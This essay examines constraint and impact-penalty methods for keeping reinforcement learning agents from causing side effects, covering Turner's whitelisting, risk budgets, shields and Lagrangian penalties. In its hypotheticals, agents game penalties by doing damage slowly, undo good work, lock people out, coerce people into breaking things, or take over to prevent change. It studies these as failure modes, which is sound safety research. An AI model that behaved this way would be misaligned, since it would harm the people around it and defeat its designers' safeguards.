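The second and third steps together contradict the fourth. Jackson and Smith add a version in which the sniper can hit both skiers with one bullet. That shot has a 17% risk, so it is forbidden, although two separate shots with the same result are each permitted.

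One reply applies the threshold to sequences of acts, which amounts to a risk budget. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects that this would prohibit almost any criminal justice system. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, the combined risk of convicting an innocent person over millions of trials would almost certainly exceed it. If each juror had a separate budget, the standard of proof would depend on which jurors had served before. Similarly, two identical robots might treat the same door differently because one had taken more risks that morning. An engineer can accept this more easily than a moral philosopher can, because a risk budget is a design choice and doesn't have to mark where an act becomes wrong.

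*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) replies that moral constraints protect individual people, so risks to different people should not be added together. Huemer answers this kind of view with the example of a soldier who can end a war in different ways. Shooting one person carries a 10.1% chance of killing an innocent. Destroying one of ten cities at random is certain to kill a million innocents, but exposes each inhabitant of the ten cities to a 10% risk. If the rule allows a risk of up to 10% per person, the soldier must destroy a city. A separate risk limit for each object in a building has the same defect, because a robot could stay under the limit for every vase and still break several on average.

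Tarsney defends judging each choice separately, with no further test for the combination. He treats the single bullet as two choices if the sniper could also have shot the skiers one at a time. If the sniper can only shoot both or neither, there is one choice, and the full 17% counts. Whether he may kill both then depends on whether he could have shot them separately, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive. For a robot, this approach is the same as the limit on each action, and it does not reduce the 63%.

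In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach considers rules that give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid some acts that are not certain to violate a constraint, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. He proves that no such rule can judge an act solely by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities. The proof still allows rules that compare an act with its alternatives, such as a rule to minimise a particular wrong. A robot following that rule would take the plan with the lowest chance of an unlisted transition and consider reward only to break ties. It would always have a permitted action, even when waiting was risky, but it would take a very long detour to reduce its risk slightly.

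Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute prohibitions. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with a finite weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight p × W. This graded penalty avoids the paradox because the weights are additive.

### Enforcing the limit while the agent learns

Probability limits can also govern an agent that is still learning what its actions do. A shield is a program that checks an agent's choices at run time and blocks those that would break a rule. In *Pilot Experimentation for Safe Exploration and Side-Effects Avoidance*, Åslund and Lomuscio (2024) built a shield modelled on the regulation of medical trials, which start with a few participants and expand if no harm appears.

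One approach divides the world into cells, which might be patients, fields or users of a recommendation system. Regulators can report a cell's state as safe or unsafe, or stay silent. A rule limits the probability that a given number of cells will be in an unsafe state after a given number of steps, and it can apply to a particular class, such as children. The rule can cover unexpected side effects because the developer doesn't have to list the unsafe states in advance.

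The agent starts with a policy that the developer knows to be safe but that may be far from optimal. As it learns, it computes a better policy, which the shield introduces one cell at a time. After each change, the shield checks the rule against the worst transition probabilities that fit the data, and undoes the change if the rule fails. Once a regulator reports a state as unsafe, the agent stops planning to enter it. The agent earns a bonus for visiting states that the regulators have not yet reported on, so that it can find out whether they are safe. This bonus is the opposite of a novelty penalty, and the shield limits the exploration it encourages.

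Åslund and Lomuscio prove that the agent obeys the rules throughout learning with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that what happens in one cell doesn't affect another, that the initial policy is safe, and that regulators never contradict each other, which the researchers call a strong assumption. Proving that the agent also approaches the best permitted reward requires further assumptions, including that some regulator can eventually report on every state.

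The method was tested on a simulated recommendation system with a regular user, a child and a moderator. More extreme content earned more reward, but the moderator was also more likely to report it. The rule allowed at most a 50% chance that anyone would be in an unsafe state two steps later. In a version where users could recover from extreme views, the shielded agent kept side effects low and was the only one to reach the optimal reward. A ban on altering the child's state and a penalty on impact both kept side effects acceptable but fell short on reward, although the ban did better early on. In a version where the most extreme state was permanent, side effects under the shield stayed acceptable but didn't decline.

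This is encouraging evidence for the shield, but it comes from a toy problem with three cells and a lenient limit. The comparison used only one penalty strength, so it provides little evidence about penalties in general. The rule also covers only the next two steps, so it doesn't limit the total risk over a long run.

### Whether a tolerant ban is still a ban

A ban that tolerates a 1% risk differs from a graded penalty most clearly when the reward is large. Suppose a shortcut breaks the vase 5% of the time and otherwise changes nothing unlisted. Its reward is 9, compared with 2 for the long way. A 1% limit excludes the shortcut, even if an error raises its reward to 9,000. A graded penalty with the vase's novelty score of 8 subtracts 0.05 × 8 × λ, or 0.4λ. To keep the robot on the long way, λ must be above 17.5 with the correct reward and above 22,495 with the mistaken one. *Probabilistic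 Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* makes the same criticism of planners that assign a large negative value to violations, since no such value guarantees a bound on their probability.

Randomising weakens the limit but doesn't remove it. A robot that may choose at random could take the shortcut in one delivery out of five and stay within a 1% limit, but it could not do so more often, however large the reward. For a fixed reward function, a planner can often reproduce a limit on expected violations by applying a penalty to each violation (a multiplier), but the penalty it needs changes with the reward.

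Below the limit, the ban discourages risk less than a graded penalty does. It treats plans with a 0.9% risk and a 0.1% risk as equally acceptable, so the robot takes the riskier one for even a slight gain in reward. A graded penalty would be nine times as large for the riskier plan.

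## Charging for unlisted changes: how a whitelist becomes an impact penalty

In June 2018, Turner proposed a soft whitelist, which charges for unlisted changes rather than forbidding them, so it needed a way to measure the size of a change. Turner's first measure used names for kinds of object, and he then suggested using distances between them. With distances, the agent could judge changes that nobody had listed, and Turner eventually considered removing the list.

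### Charging for a shift in belief

In Turner's method, the agent divides what it sees into objects and assigns probabilities to what each object is. It might give one object a 50% chance of being a chair, a 30% chance of being a phone and a 20% chance of being a computer. These probabilities can shift when the agent acts. The penalty is proportional to the total probability that moves between classes, excluding moves the whitelist permits.

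Suppose a robot is 90% sure that an object is a vase and 10% sure that it is a heap of shards. After the robot drives through it, those probabilities are 20% and 80%. A probability of 0.7 has moved from "vase" to "shards", so the robot receives a penalty of 0.7λ. This version treats every unlisted change of class equally, so breaking a vase brings no larger a penalty than tearing an envelope.

The supervisor builds the list by showing the agent videos of acceptable changes. Each entry is a pair of classes with a direction, so the list can allow shards to become a vase without allowing the reverse. Turner wanted this direction because earlier proposals lacked it. For example, a penalty on the total distance particles move is as large for saving a vase as for breaking one.

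In a comment comparing his method with the hard ban of Zhang, Durfee and Singh, Turner wrote the result as a new reward function:

R̄(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − Penalty_W(s, s′)

The whitelist W affects the agent only through reward. This makes the method easy to adopt, because many algorithms that can learn to maximise R can also learn to maximise R̄. Unlike the zero-visit constraint, the penalty also leaves the agent with a plan when every action could cause an unlisted change.

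### The test in 100 grid worlds

Turner tested the method in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of up to 5 by 5 cells. One agent used Q-learning, a standard way to learn by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each state. The other used Q-learning with the whitelist penalty added. Both earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly, and the reward function had no explicit penalty for breaking objects.

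Turner simulated an imperfect camera by drawing the agent's confidence in each object's true class from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation that he varied from 0 to 0.175. He used a Bayesian calculation to estimate the probability that a shift in belief came from noise rather than a real change.

The ordinary learner broke over 80 vases. At reasonable levels of noise, the whitelist agent completed every level without breaking anything. With more noise, it failed to reach the goal in up to 10 of the 100 levels.

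The experiment shows that a short list of permitted changes can replace separate penalties for each kind of breakage, at least when somebody has supplied suitable classes. It did not include a hard ban, but a ban would probably have worked poorly with the simulated camera. An agent that is only about 80% sure of what it sees has beliefs that shift slightly all the time, and if each shift counted as a violation, the agent could hardly move.

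### From names to distances

A list of named changes quickly becomes long. A robot that may repaint tiles in any of ten colours needs 90 entries, one for each ordered pair of colours. Turner's refinement, latent-space whitelisting, replaces the names with points in a latent space, where a neural network represents each object's position as a list of numbers. In a well-constructed space, similar objects should lie close together, although Turner thought this needed further investigation.

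The supervisor again demonstrates acceptable changes, and the agent records where each one starts and ends. If an object then moves from z₁ to z₂, its novelty score is:

n(z₁, z₂) = the smallest value of d(z₁, u) + d(z₂, v) over all listed changes (u, v)

Here d is the straight-line distance between two points. The score is low if some listed change starts near z₁ and ends near z₂. Turner compared the listed changes to one-way wormholes. Passing through a wormhole adds nothing to the score, but the distance to its entrance and the distance from its exit both do.

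For a simple example, suppose the space is a line and the only listed change is a cupboard opening, which moves the cupboard from 0 to 10:

| Change | Start | End | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cupboard opens | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A door opens | 0.5 | 10.5 | 1 |
| A crate moves | 1.5 | 11.5 | 3 |
| A vase breaks | 4 | 14 | 8 |

These are the novelty scores from the earlier delivery example. The designer listed only the cupboard, but opening the door now carries only a small penalty because it resembles opening a cupboard.

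Turner offered the formula as one possibility, and it needs an addition before an agent could use it. An object that stays at 5 would score 5 + 5 = 10, which is more than the broken vase. The score should be the smaller of the formula's value and the direct distance d(z₁, z₂), which corresponds to travelling without the wormhole. The unchanged object then scores 0, and the scores in the table stay the same. Closing the cupboard scores the full distance of 10 because the wormhole runs only one way.

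### Painted tiles and traffic lights

The ability to generalise from examples can also make harmful changes easy. Turner describes a robot that has a can of blue paint and a reward for finding the shortest path of blue tiles. An ordinary agent may learn to paint the red tiles blue. A whitelist that omits this change penalises the repainting heavily, even though the designer never thought of it.

But a designer may want a robot that can repaint tiles. A commenter on Turner's post pointed out that the demonstrations won't include every pair of colours, so the agent has to generalise from the pairs it has seen, and asked how it could do this without also concluding that a traffic light may turn from green to red because it may turn from red to green. Turner didn't see how to expect sensible generalisation. In a latent space, one permitted repainting would reduce the penalty for other repaintings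 but not remove it, and he wasn't sure how serious the problem was.

The distance formula with the added direct route penalises reversing a listed change by the full distance between the two colours, whether a tile or a traffic light has changed. This penalty is a sensible precaution for the light but needlessly high for the tile. The two cases differ in how people use the colours, and a network that has learned only from images may contain no information about that.

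Chains of changes raise a similar problem. Turner held that whitelists are closed under transitivity, so if a may become b and b may become c, then a may become c. The same commenter objected that going through b may be much harder for the agent than going directly. Turner replied that he was describing people's preferences, since someone who accepts both steps should accept the result over time. That is reasonable when only the result matters, but sometimes the intermediate step matters too. A traffic light may turn from green to amber and from amber to red, but a light that turns straight from green to red gives drivers no warning.

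### Removing the list

In a later discussion, Turner considered an agent with no whitelist. The agent would predict which changes would occur at each moment if it did nothing, then lose reward according to how far the actual changes in latent space were from the predicted ones. A commenter asked in what sense this was still whitelisting, and Turner agreed that it wasn't. It is an impact penalty, which reduces the agent's reward according to how much it changes the world. Its baseline, the course of events used for comparison, is what would have happened without the agent.

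The soft whitelist and this impact penalty are versions of one formula:

R̄(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − λ·D(s, s′; A)

A is the set of changes allowed at that moment. D measures how far what happens to each object is from the nearest thing allowed for it, and adds up these distances over all objects. A can contain the whitelist W, the agent's prediction B of what would happen to each object without the agent, or both. An unchanged object scores 0 if A includes W, but if A contains only B, it scores 0 only if it would also have stayed the same without the agent.

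| Allowed set A | Penalty scale λ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | No restraint |
| W | Positive and finite | Soft whitelist |
| W | Infinite | Hard ban |
| W and B | Positive and finite | Soft whitelist with a baseline |
| B | Positive and finite | Impact penalty |

The row for the hard ban holds only if at least one plan is certain to stay within W. If no plan is certain to, the ban leaves the agent without a permitted plan, whereas an agent that is charged for unlisted changes will, as λ grows, choose the plan with the smallest expected distance from the list.

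Turner's original post already contained a way to combine a list with a baseline. Each unlisted transition gets a quota equal to the number of times it would have occurred without the agent, and the agent is penalized only for transitions beyond that quota. This removes the penalty for a vase that would have broken anyway. However, the quota doesn't distinguish between vases, so if a cat was about to knock over one vase, a robot that stops the cat can break another without penalty.

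### What the designer gives up

With an empty list, the designer can't permit a particular change. In the delivery example, the parcel stays where it is if the robot does nothing, so a penalty based only on that baseline penalizes the robot for delivering it, while the whitelist exempts the handover. The designer could lower λ until delivery is worth the penalty, but that would also reduce the penalty for breaking the vase.

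The penalty also ignores the direction of a change. If a vase would have fallen without the robot, catching it departs from the baseline just as breaking a safe vase does. Turner had found the same fault in the penalty on particle movement. The designer also can't add an entry to permit a harmless change that turns out to be useful. Turner had wanted his agent to propose additions to its list, for example when one unlisted transition blocked many good plans. He added that the agent should be indifferent to the answer, so that it has no reason to manipulate the person who decides.

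Turner thought the version without a list might still be preferable because it could keep an agent's impact low fairly reliably, though he saw that it would tie the world to one particular history. The commenter expected it to stop agents from finding unforeseen solutions unless a high reward could outweigh the penalty.

In return, the designer no longer has to predict which changes will come up. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) calls it impractical to penalise every bad effect explicitly. Its method, attainable utility preservation, measures the agent's ability to earn other rewards, while a related penalty, relative reachability, measures which states the agent can still reach.

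### Changes that the penalty misses

Removing the list doesn't help with changes the agent fails to notice, and it can miss some because of how it handles noise. Turner's agent reduces the penalty for a shift in belief according to how likely it is that noise caused the shift. A 70-point shift from "vase" to "shards" in one step is hard to mistake for noise, but spread over 700 steps it is only a tenth of a point per step, so an agent could avoid the penalty by doing its damage slowly. Turner thought an advanced agent with accurate beliefs wouldn't have this problem. For other agents, the designer could also compare today's beliefs with last week's, but without a good baseline this would penalize the agent for ordinary wear. A hard ban that tolerates some sensor noise can also miss slow damage.

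Objects also continue to change while the agent isn't looking. A robot might start a leak, leave the room, and return to find a damp carpet that it mistakes for a new object. It would see no change in the old carpet and incur no penalty. To prevent this, the agent has to keep track of objects it can't see and recognise them later.

The measure also depends on how the agent divides the world into objects. In Turner's example, an agent's whitelist does not allow a floor to break apart into tiles. If the agent later sees the floor as separate tiles, it no longer counts removing them as a change. Latent-space whitelisting has a similar problem. When engineers retrain the network, the points move, and the recorded start and end of a permitted change may no longer correspond to the same objects. The features used in a hard ban are equally vulnerable to changes in how the world is described.

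Some harmful changes leave an object in the same class. Turner's example is a strong magnet that wipes a hard drive. The drive is still a hard drive, so the penalty is zero, and he did not know how to represent the lost data even in a latent space. In *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, Klassen and colleagues (2022) study the related problem of unintended changes to what agents know or believe, and describe how a learning agent can avoid harmful ones in some cases. A wiped disk is a slightly different problem, because the data is gone even if nobody learns of it.

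A penalty based on classes also ignores movement. The crate in the delivery example remains a crate wherever the robot pushes it. Another commenter worried about objects that an agent drops where nobody can retrieve them. Turner admitted that he hadn't considered this, but thought many worries about moving objects should go away if the moves led to no unlisted change of class. The penalty would apply if a robot put a person into space without a suit, because the person would die, but not if it dropped keys down a drain, because they would still be keys.

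The method can also penalize changes that never happened. Suppose the robot moves closer to the object that is probably a chair but might be a phone or a computer, and sees that it is a phone. Then 0.7 of the probability shifts to "phone", though the object has not changed. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that penalizing shifts in belief gives an agent a reason to learn as little as possible. Turner had noticed this too, but he treated it as part of the wider problem of making agents want accurate beliefs.

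Demski also suspected that an agent already sure of what it would do might avoid the penalty, because it would expect the consequences and its beliefs would not change. Turner replied that his method compares beliefs about an object at one moment with beliefs about it at the next. That comparison still detects a vase turning into shards when the agent fully expected the breakage, so the objection seems to fail against the version he described.

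### Paying to control other people

Even an agent that notices every change correctly still has to decide whose changes count. Turner calls an agent clingy if it prevents other people from having effects as well as limiting its own, and he acknowledged that his whitelist agents were clingy.

In the delivery robot example, suppose a visitor has a 50% chance of knocking over the vase, which has a novelty score of 8. If the penalty covers changes by anyone, the robot's expected penalty is 4λ. The robot could lock the visitor out, which is an unlisted change with a score of 1, but the two minutes this takes would reduce its reward by 2. Locking the door gives the better expected outcome if λ + 2 is less than 4λ, that is, when λ is above about 0.67. Raising λ to protect the vase from the robot therefore also increases the robot's incentive to lock people out.

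A robot penalized for unlisted changes locks the door only if the loss from doing so is smaller than the expected penalty for leaving it unlocked. A robot under the zero-visit constraint can't lock the door, because that is an unlisted change. But if standing in the doorway would keep the visitor out, it must stand there, even if that means never delivering the parcel.

Turner worried that the easiest way for a more capable agent to avoid penalties might be to put everything that could change into some kind of protected stasis and then pursue its goal around it. Even good deeds can lead to penalties. Curing a sick person may be on the whitelist, but people who survive go on to break things and make other unlisted changes. A clingy agent then has a reason to leave them sick, or to cure them and keep them in stasis.

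### Demski's criticism

Demski considered clinginess the most damaging problem Turner had named. He argued that adding a safeguard to an AI that already has the right goals should not give it wrong ones. Whitelisting fails this test because it gives the AI a reason to reduce everyone's effects on the world. In the extreme case, the AI might try to take over everything within its reach to install safeguards against change.

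He also objected to Turner's claim that whitelisting would contribute to safety in the short and medium term. He thought a method that works for a cleaning robot but fails for a very intelligent system could lead people to believe they had taken enough care.

Turner replied that he had already expressed doubt about whether the method would work for very capable systems. He saw value in publishing an imperfect idea and showing where it fails. He had also compared whitelisting with an off-switch, which doesn't give an AI good goals either but may still be worth having. He largely agreed with Demski about clinginess. He thought whitelisting came close to what people want when an agent acts alone, but that it ignored the harm of restricting other people's freedom.

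Demski's test is demanding, but it reveals a real problem, which the delivery robot has at a λ of only 1. The damage a clingy agent can do depends on its abilities. A delivery robot can lock a door or stand in the way, while an agent that controls the whole building could keep everyone out.

### Charging only for what the agent caused

A commenter suggested combining the whitelist with an inaction baseline, so that the agent would be penalized only for unlisted transitions that would not have happened if it had done nothing. The visitor has a 50% chance of breaking the vase whether or not the robot is there, so the robot expects no penalty for leaving the visitor alone. Locking the door would be penalized and have no benefit. The combined method requires the agent to simulate what would happen without it, or to have a model of what causes what.

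Turner thought this only partly solved the problem, because people react to what the agent does. If the robot delivers a parcel, the recipient opens it, which nobody would have done that day without the robot. Unless the whitelist includes opening parcels, the robot loses reward when the recipient opens this one, so it has a reason to stop them.

It is also unclear what would happen if the agent did nothing. Turner pointed out that people would probably conclude the design had failed and try another. The baseline for an idle delivery robot would then include whatever its replacement does.

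An inaction baseline can also make the agent undo its own good work, a problem known as offsetting. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the robot earns 5 for saving it. In the baseline, the vase breaks. If the penalty compares the actual world with the baseline every minute, with a novelty score of 8 and a λ of 0.1, the robot loses 0.8 for each minute the vase stays whole, or 48 after an hour. The robot therefore scores higher if it saves the vase, collects the reward and then smashes the vase.

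Comparing changes instead of states doesn't solve this. Suppose an agent deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone. Whatever people do afterwards is a change that would not have occurred without the agent, so the agent can reduce its penalty by stopping them. Turner claimed that whitelisting avoids offsetting. The commenter who suggested the baseline doubted this, because the list would have to include every important long-term consequence of the goal, such as longer lives if the goal is to cure cancer.

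### Starting the baseline again at each step

At every step, a stepwise baseline compares what happens if the agent acts now with what happens if it does nothing from now on. Once the robot has saved the vase, the baseline includes an intact vase. Keeping the vase then brings no penalty but smashing it does, so the robot no longer has an incentive to undo the rescue.

A simple stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will drop it three steps later. At the first step, the only difference from doing nothing is that the vase is on the belt, which the whitelist may permit. By the time the vase breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the breakage is part of the baseline and isn't penalized. A designer could penalize putting vases on belts, but in a vase factory this may discourage the robot from doing its assigned task.

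Demski had described a more general form of this difficulty. A penalty that covers only immediate effects gives the agent no reason to prevent vases from falling after it has finished. If the penalty covers long-term effects, the agent may try to stop anything from changing, or to make the world look as if it had never done its task. His example was an AI that cures a fatal disease and then kills the patient.

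Turner's solution was to run two simulations for each step of the plan. In one, the agent takes the step and then stops for good. In the other, it stops for good before taking the step. The agent is penalized for an effect that appears only in the first simulation and also occurs at the same time under the full plan. Putting the vase on the belt therefore carries the same penalty as breaking it. The condition about the full plan exempts a robot that pushes a vase off a table and catches it, because the vase would break if the robot stopped after the push but doesn't break under the full plan.

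The number of simulations grows only linearly with the number of steps, but each one has to be accurate. Turner assumed the agent could perfectly predict people's behaviour and the consequences of its own actions. A real agent could avoid the penalty by causing changes through chains of events too complicated for its model to predict.

Turner's method also doesn't penalize the agent for what people choose to do in response to it. The recipient can now open the parcel without the robot being penalized, which solves the problem of clinginess. But a robot that wants the vase out of its way can also avoid a penalty by threatening someone into smashing it. Penalizing the agent for other people's reactions gives it a reason to control them, while ignoring those reactions lets it use people to make changes it would be penalized for making itself. Turner suspected that no simple rule could avoid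 this dilemma, because the rule would have to distinguish forcing someone to break a vase at gunpoint from doing something after which they decide to break it themselves. He knew of no way to do that without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

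## How large a penalty must be to work as a ban

A soft whitelist with an infinite λ acts as a hard ban, but a finite λ can have the same effect. Let V_W be the value of the best plan that stays on the whitelist. An unlisted plan π scores less than this if V(π) − λ·N(π) < V_W, or in other words if:

λ > (V(π) − V_W) / N(π)

The right-hand side is the plan's extra reward per unit of novelty. If λ exceeds this ratio for every unlisted plan, the agent always prefers a permitted plan, so the penalty works as a ban.

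In the delivery example, V_W is 2, or 0 if the long way round is closed. The λ needed to deter each unlisted plan is then:

| Unlisted plan | Novelty score | Long way open | Long way closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Shove the crate | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Go through the vase | 8 | 0.88 | 1.13 |

The penalty threshold is 4 when the long way is open and 6 when it is closed. In both cases, this is the penalty needed to deter the agent from using the door. Going through the vase earns more, but a smaller penalty deters it because its novelty score is high.

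Small novelty scores can make the threshold very high. If a change with a score of 0.01 saves the robot one minute, λ has to exceed 100 to prevent it. If scores can be arbitrarily close to 0, there may be no finite threshold unless the designer sets a minimum charge for every unlisted change. Small probabilities have a similar effect. For the shortcut that breaks the vase 5% of the time, λ had to exceed 17.5. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected novelty is 0.008 and λ has to exceed 875.

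The threshold is always finite if the world has finitely many states and actions and at least one policy is certain to stay on the whitelist. In such a world, some policy that never randomises has the highest score after the penalty, and there are only finitely many such policies for the penalty to rule out.

### Why designers rarely know the threshold

To calculate the threshold, a designer must know the agent's best permitted plan and the unlisted plan that offers the most extra reward per unit of novelty. Both can change after the designer chooses λ. With λ at 5, the delivery robot obeys the whitelist until builders close the long way round. Opening the door then scores 6 − 5 = 1, which is better than doing nothing.

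A more capable agent may also find plans that nobody has considered. Suppose a better planner finds that the robot can use a goods lift, for a net reward of 8.5 and a novelty score of 0.5. The threshold rises from 4 to 13. The designer would have had no warning from tests with the old planner, because the robot obeyed the whitelist in all of them.

The penalty must also be larger when the benefits last longer. Suppose an unlisted change raises an agent's reward by 1 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the change is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a single charge of 50 doesn't deter the agent. With a discount factor of 0.999, it is worth 1,000. Delay also increases the charge required. With a discount factor of 0.99, a charge that comes 100 steps after the benefit begins must exceed 273 to outweigh the benefit.

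### Penalties that are provably large enough

A designer who can't calculate the threshold may still be able to find an upper bound on it. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive one from the range of possible rewards. They assume a deterministic world in which an engineer has listed the unsafe states and the reward per step lies between r_min and r_max. Some other states are irrecoverable, which means that every sequence of actions from them leads to an unsafe state. For example, a car may be going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. The method assumes that a violation follows within H steps of entering an irrecoverable state. An agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step. From any safe state, the optimal policy then takes only safe actions if:

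C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The proof compares the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent earns at most r_max per step for H steps and then −C per step forever. After a safe action, it can stay safe and earn at least r_min per step forever.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C only has to exceed about 0.106. Applied at every step forever, this is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6. The penalty can be this small because the violation also ends all further reward. But a robot that breaks a vase can usually keep making deliveries. If the agent could still earn up to 1 per step after the violation, the same reasoning would require a single penalty of about 111. The formula therefore can't be used directly to set a whitelist penalty, at least for changes that leave the agent able to work.

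Thomas and colleagues also outline an extension to random outcomes, but it seems not to work as written. They call an action irrecoverable if the chance of an eventual violation is at least p, and assume that after such an action the violation occurs within H steps with probability at least q. The derivation divides by q·γ^H − p, which must be positive for the bound to hold. But the paper states that q is at most p, which makes the divisor negative.

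Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a bound that covers random outcomes. Their agent performs an undiscounted task that finishes in either a safe or an unsafe final state. They call a policy safe if it makes the chance of an unsafe ending as low as possible from every state, so even a safe policy may sometimes end badly. The optimal policy is safe in this sense if the reward for an unsafe ending is below:

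min{R_min, (R_min − R_max)·D/K}

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. D is the diameter, the largest expected number of steps to finish among policies that are sure to finish. K is the controllability, which measures how much the agent's choices affect the chance of a safe ending. Each pair of policies has a state from which their chances of a safe ending differ most, and K is the smallest of these differences across all pairs.

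In the paper's simplest example, each step costs 1, and the agent can reach the goal in two steps or an unsafe state in one. If nothing is random, D is 2 and K is 1, so the penalty must exceed 2. With a smaller penalty, the agent does better by ending the task early in the unsafe state. If actions go wrong with probability p, K falls to 1 − 2p. At p = 0.45, K is 0.1, so the same D requires a penalty ten times as large.

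The formula gives a penalty that is large enough, but not necessarily the smallest that works. Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for every reward function, which is too strong. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 0 and the agent makes a single choice between a safe ending worth 0 and an unsafe one. The formula gives −1, but a reward of −0.5 for the unsafe ending is enough to make the agent choose the safe one.

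Computing D and K exactly would require knowing how every policy performs. The practical version uses the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far, which in effect assumes that K is 1. In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting any hazards. It failed far less often with the estimated penalty than with two constraint methods set to allow no violations, but it also earned less reward. This result supports penalties, but the researchers had changed the task so that any collision ended the episode, as their theorem requires.

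### Letting an algorithm adjust λ

Another approach is to state the limit and let an algorithm search for λ. Suppose a plan's expected novelty may be at most β. The limit and the reward combine into one function, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ·(N(π) − β)

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ with a step size η:

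new λ = max(0, λ + η·(N(π) − β))

The multiplier rises while the agent's novelty exceeds the limit and falls when its novelty is below the limit. For the delivery robot, take β = 0 and η = 0.1, and start with λ = 0. The first trip breaks the vase and raises λ to 0.8. The robot then shoves the crate once and opens the door about 30 times before λ passes 4 and the robot settles on the long way. The designer didn't have to calculate the threshold, but the robot broke the ban on more than 30 trips to find it, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so in a building.

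Duality theory can help determine whether a multiplier can recover the best policy within the limit. For each λ, let d(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. This is never less than the value of the best policy within the limit, because the second term can't reduce the score of a policy that satisfies the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes d(λ). Any remaining difference between this minimum and the value of the best policy within the limit is called the duality gap.

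Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that there is no duality gap if rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). The proof uses the occupancy measures from the linear program for the hard ban. An average of two policies' occupancy measures is always the occupancy measure of some policy, so the best achievable reward changes with the limit along a concave curve, and multipliers can reach every point on it. They also show that representing the policy with a neural network adds only a very small gap if the network can approximate any policy closely.

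The theorem doesn't directly cover a hard ban, because novelty can't be negative, so no policy can stay strictly below a limit of 0. But in a world with finitely many states and actions, the problem is a linear program, which has no duality gap as long as it has a solution.

Uncertainty about the world can bring the gap back. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies constraints that must hold under model uncertainty. In its example, a transition probability can lie anywhere between two bounds, and the gap is positive unless the bounds coincide. This matters for unlisted changes because an agent often has very little data about them.

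### When only a random mixture is optimal

Even with zero duality gap, finding the right λ may not be enough to find the right policy, as the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári explains in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). Constrained learning may therefore take more than ordinary learning plus what *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the "relatively simple task of finding optimal dual variables".

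Suppose the delivery robot has only two plans, the long way and the door, and its average novelty may be at most 0.5. Its best policy is to open the door on a randomly chosen half of its trips, for an average reward of 4. After the penalty, the long way scores 2 and the door scores 6 − λ. The robot always opens the door if λ is below 4 and never does if λ is above 4. At exactly 4, both plans and every mixture of them score 2, so no fixed λ singles out the even mixture. With λ at 4, opening the door on every trip scores just as well, even though it gives twice the permitted novelty.

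Szepesvári's smallest example has the same structure, with a single state and two actions. The agent has to take the first action at least half the time, even though it earns less. He simulated an algorithm that updates both the policy and λ. When λ changed more slowly than the policy, λ reached its optimal value but the policy kept swinging between the two actions. When λ changed faster, the policy converged to the correct mixture, though slowly and with some oscillation. According to Szepesvári, nearly all the papers that use two speeds for these problems make λ the slower one. Paternain and colleagues also describe algorithms with a slower λ and prove that they converge to the optimal solution, but Szepesvári's example shows that the final policy can break the limit even when λ is correct.

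Many designers prefer a robot that doesn't choose at random, because it is hard to explain why the robot opened the door on one trip and not the next. But Szepesvári proves that checking whether any deterministic policy (one without random choices) satisfies the limits is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works in every case.

The post is partly about Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári concludes that constrained problems generally can't be turned into ordinary ones with the same states and actions. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) similarly conclude that no reward that depends only on the current state and action, and stays the same over time, can express every goal in a wider class that includes constrained problems.

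A hard ban avoids this difficulty. Its limit is 0, the lowest possible novelty, so mixing in an unlisted plan always breaks the limit. Any λ above the threshold makes every permitted optimum score higher than every unlisted plan, so the designer doesn't need an exact value. Risk budgets, by contrast, allow some violations, and the best policy may use up the whole allowance.

### The case for constraints in deep learning

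Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should state non-negotiable requirements in deep learning as constraints. They object to the usual practice of adding a requirement to the training objective, weighted by a fixed coefficient, and hoping that the result is acceptable.

Their first reason is that the right coefficient may not exist. Their example is minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε. With a fixed penalty, the problem becomes minimising cos x + c·sin x. If c is below 1, the answer is π/2, which exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the answer is 0, which is stricter than necessary and gives the worst possible value of cos x. No c produces the correct answer. A hard ban, however, corresponds to a limit of 0, for which x = 0 is correct and any c above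 1 produces it.

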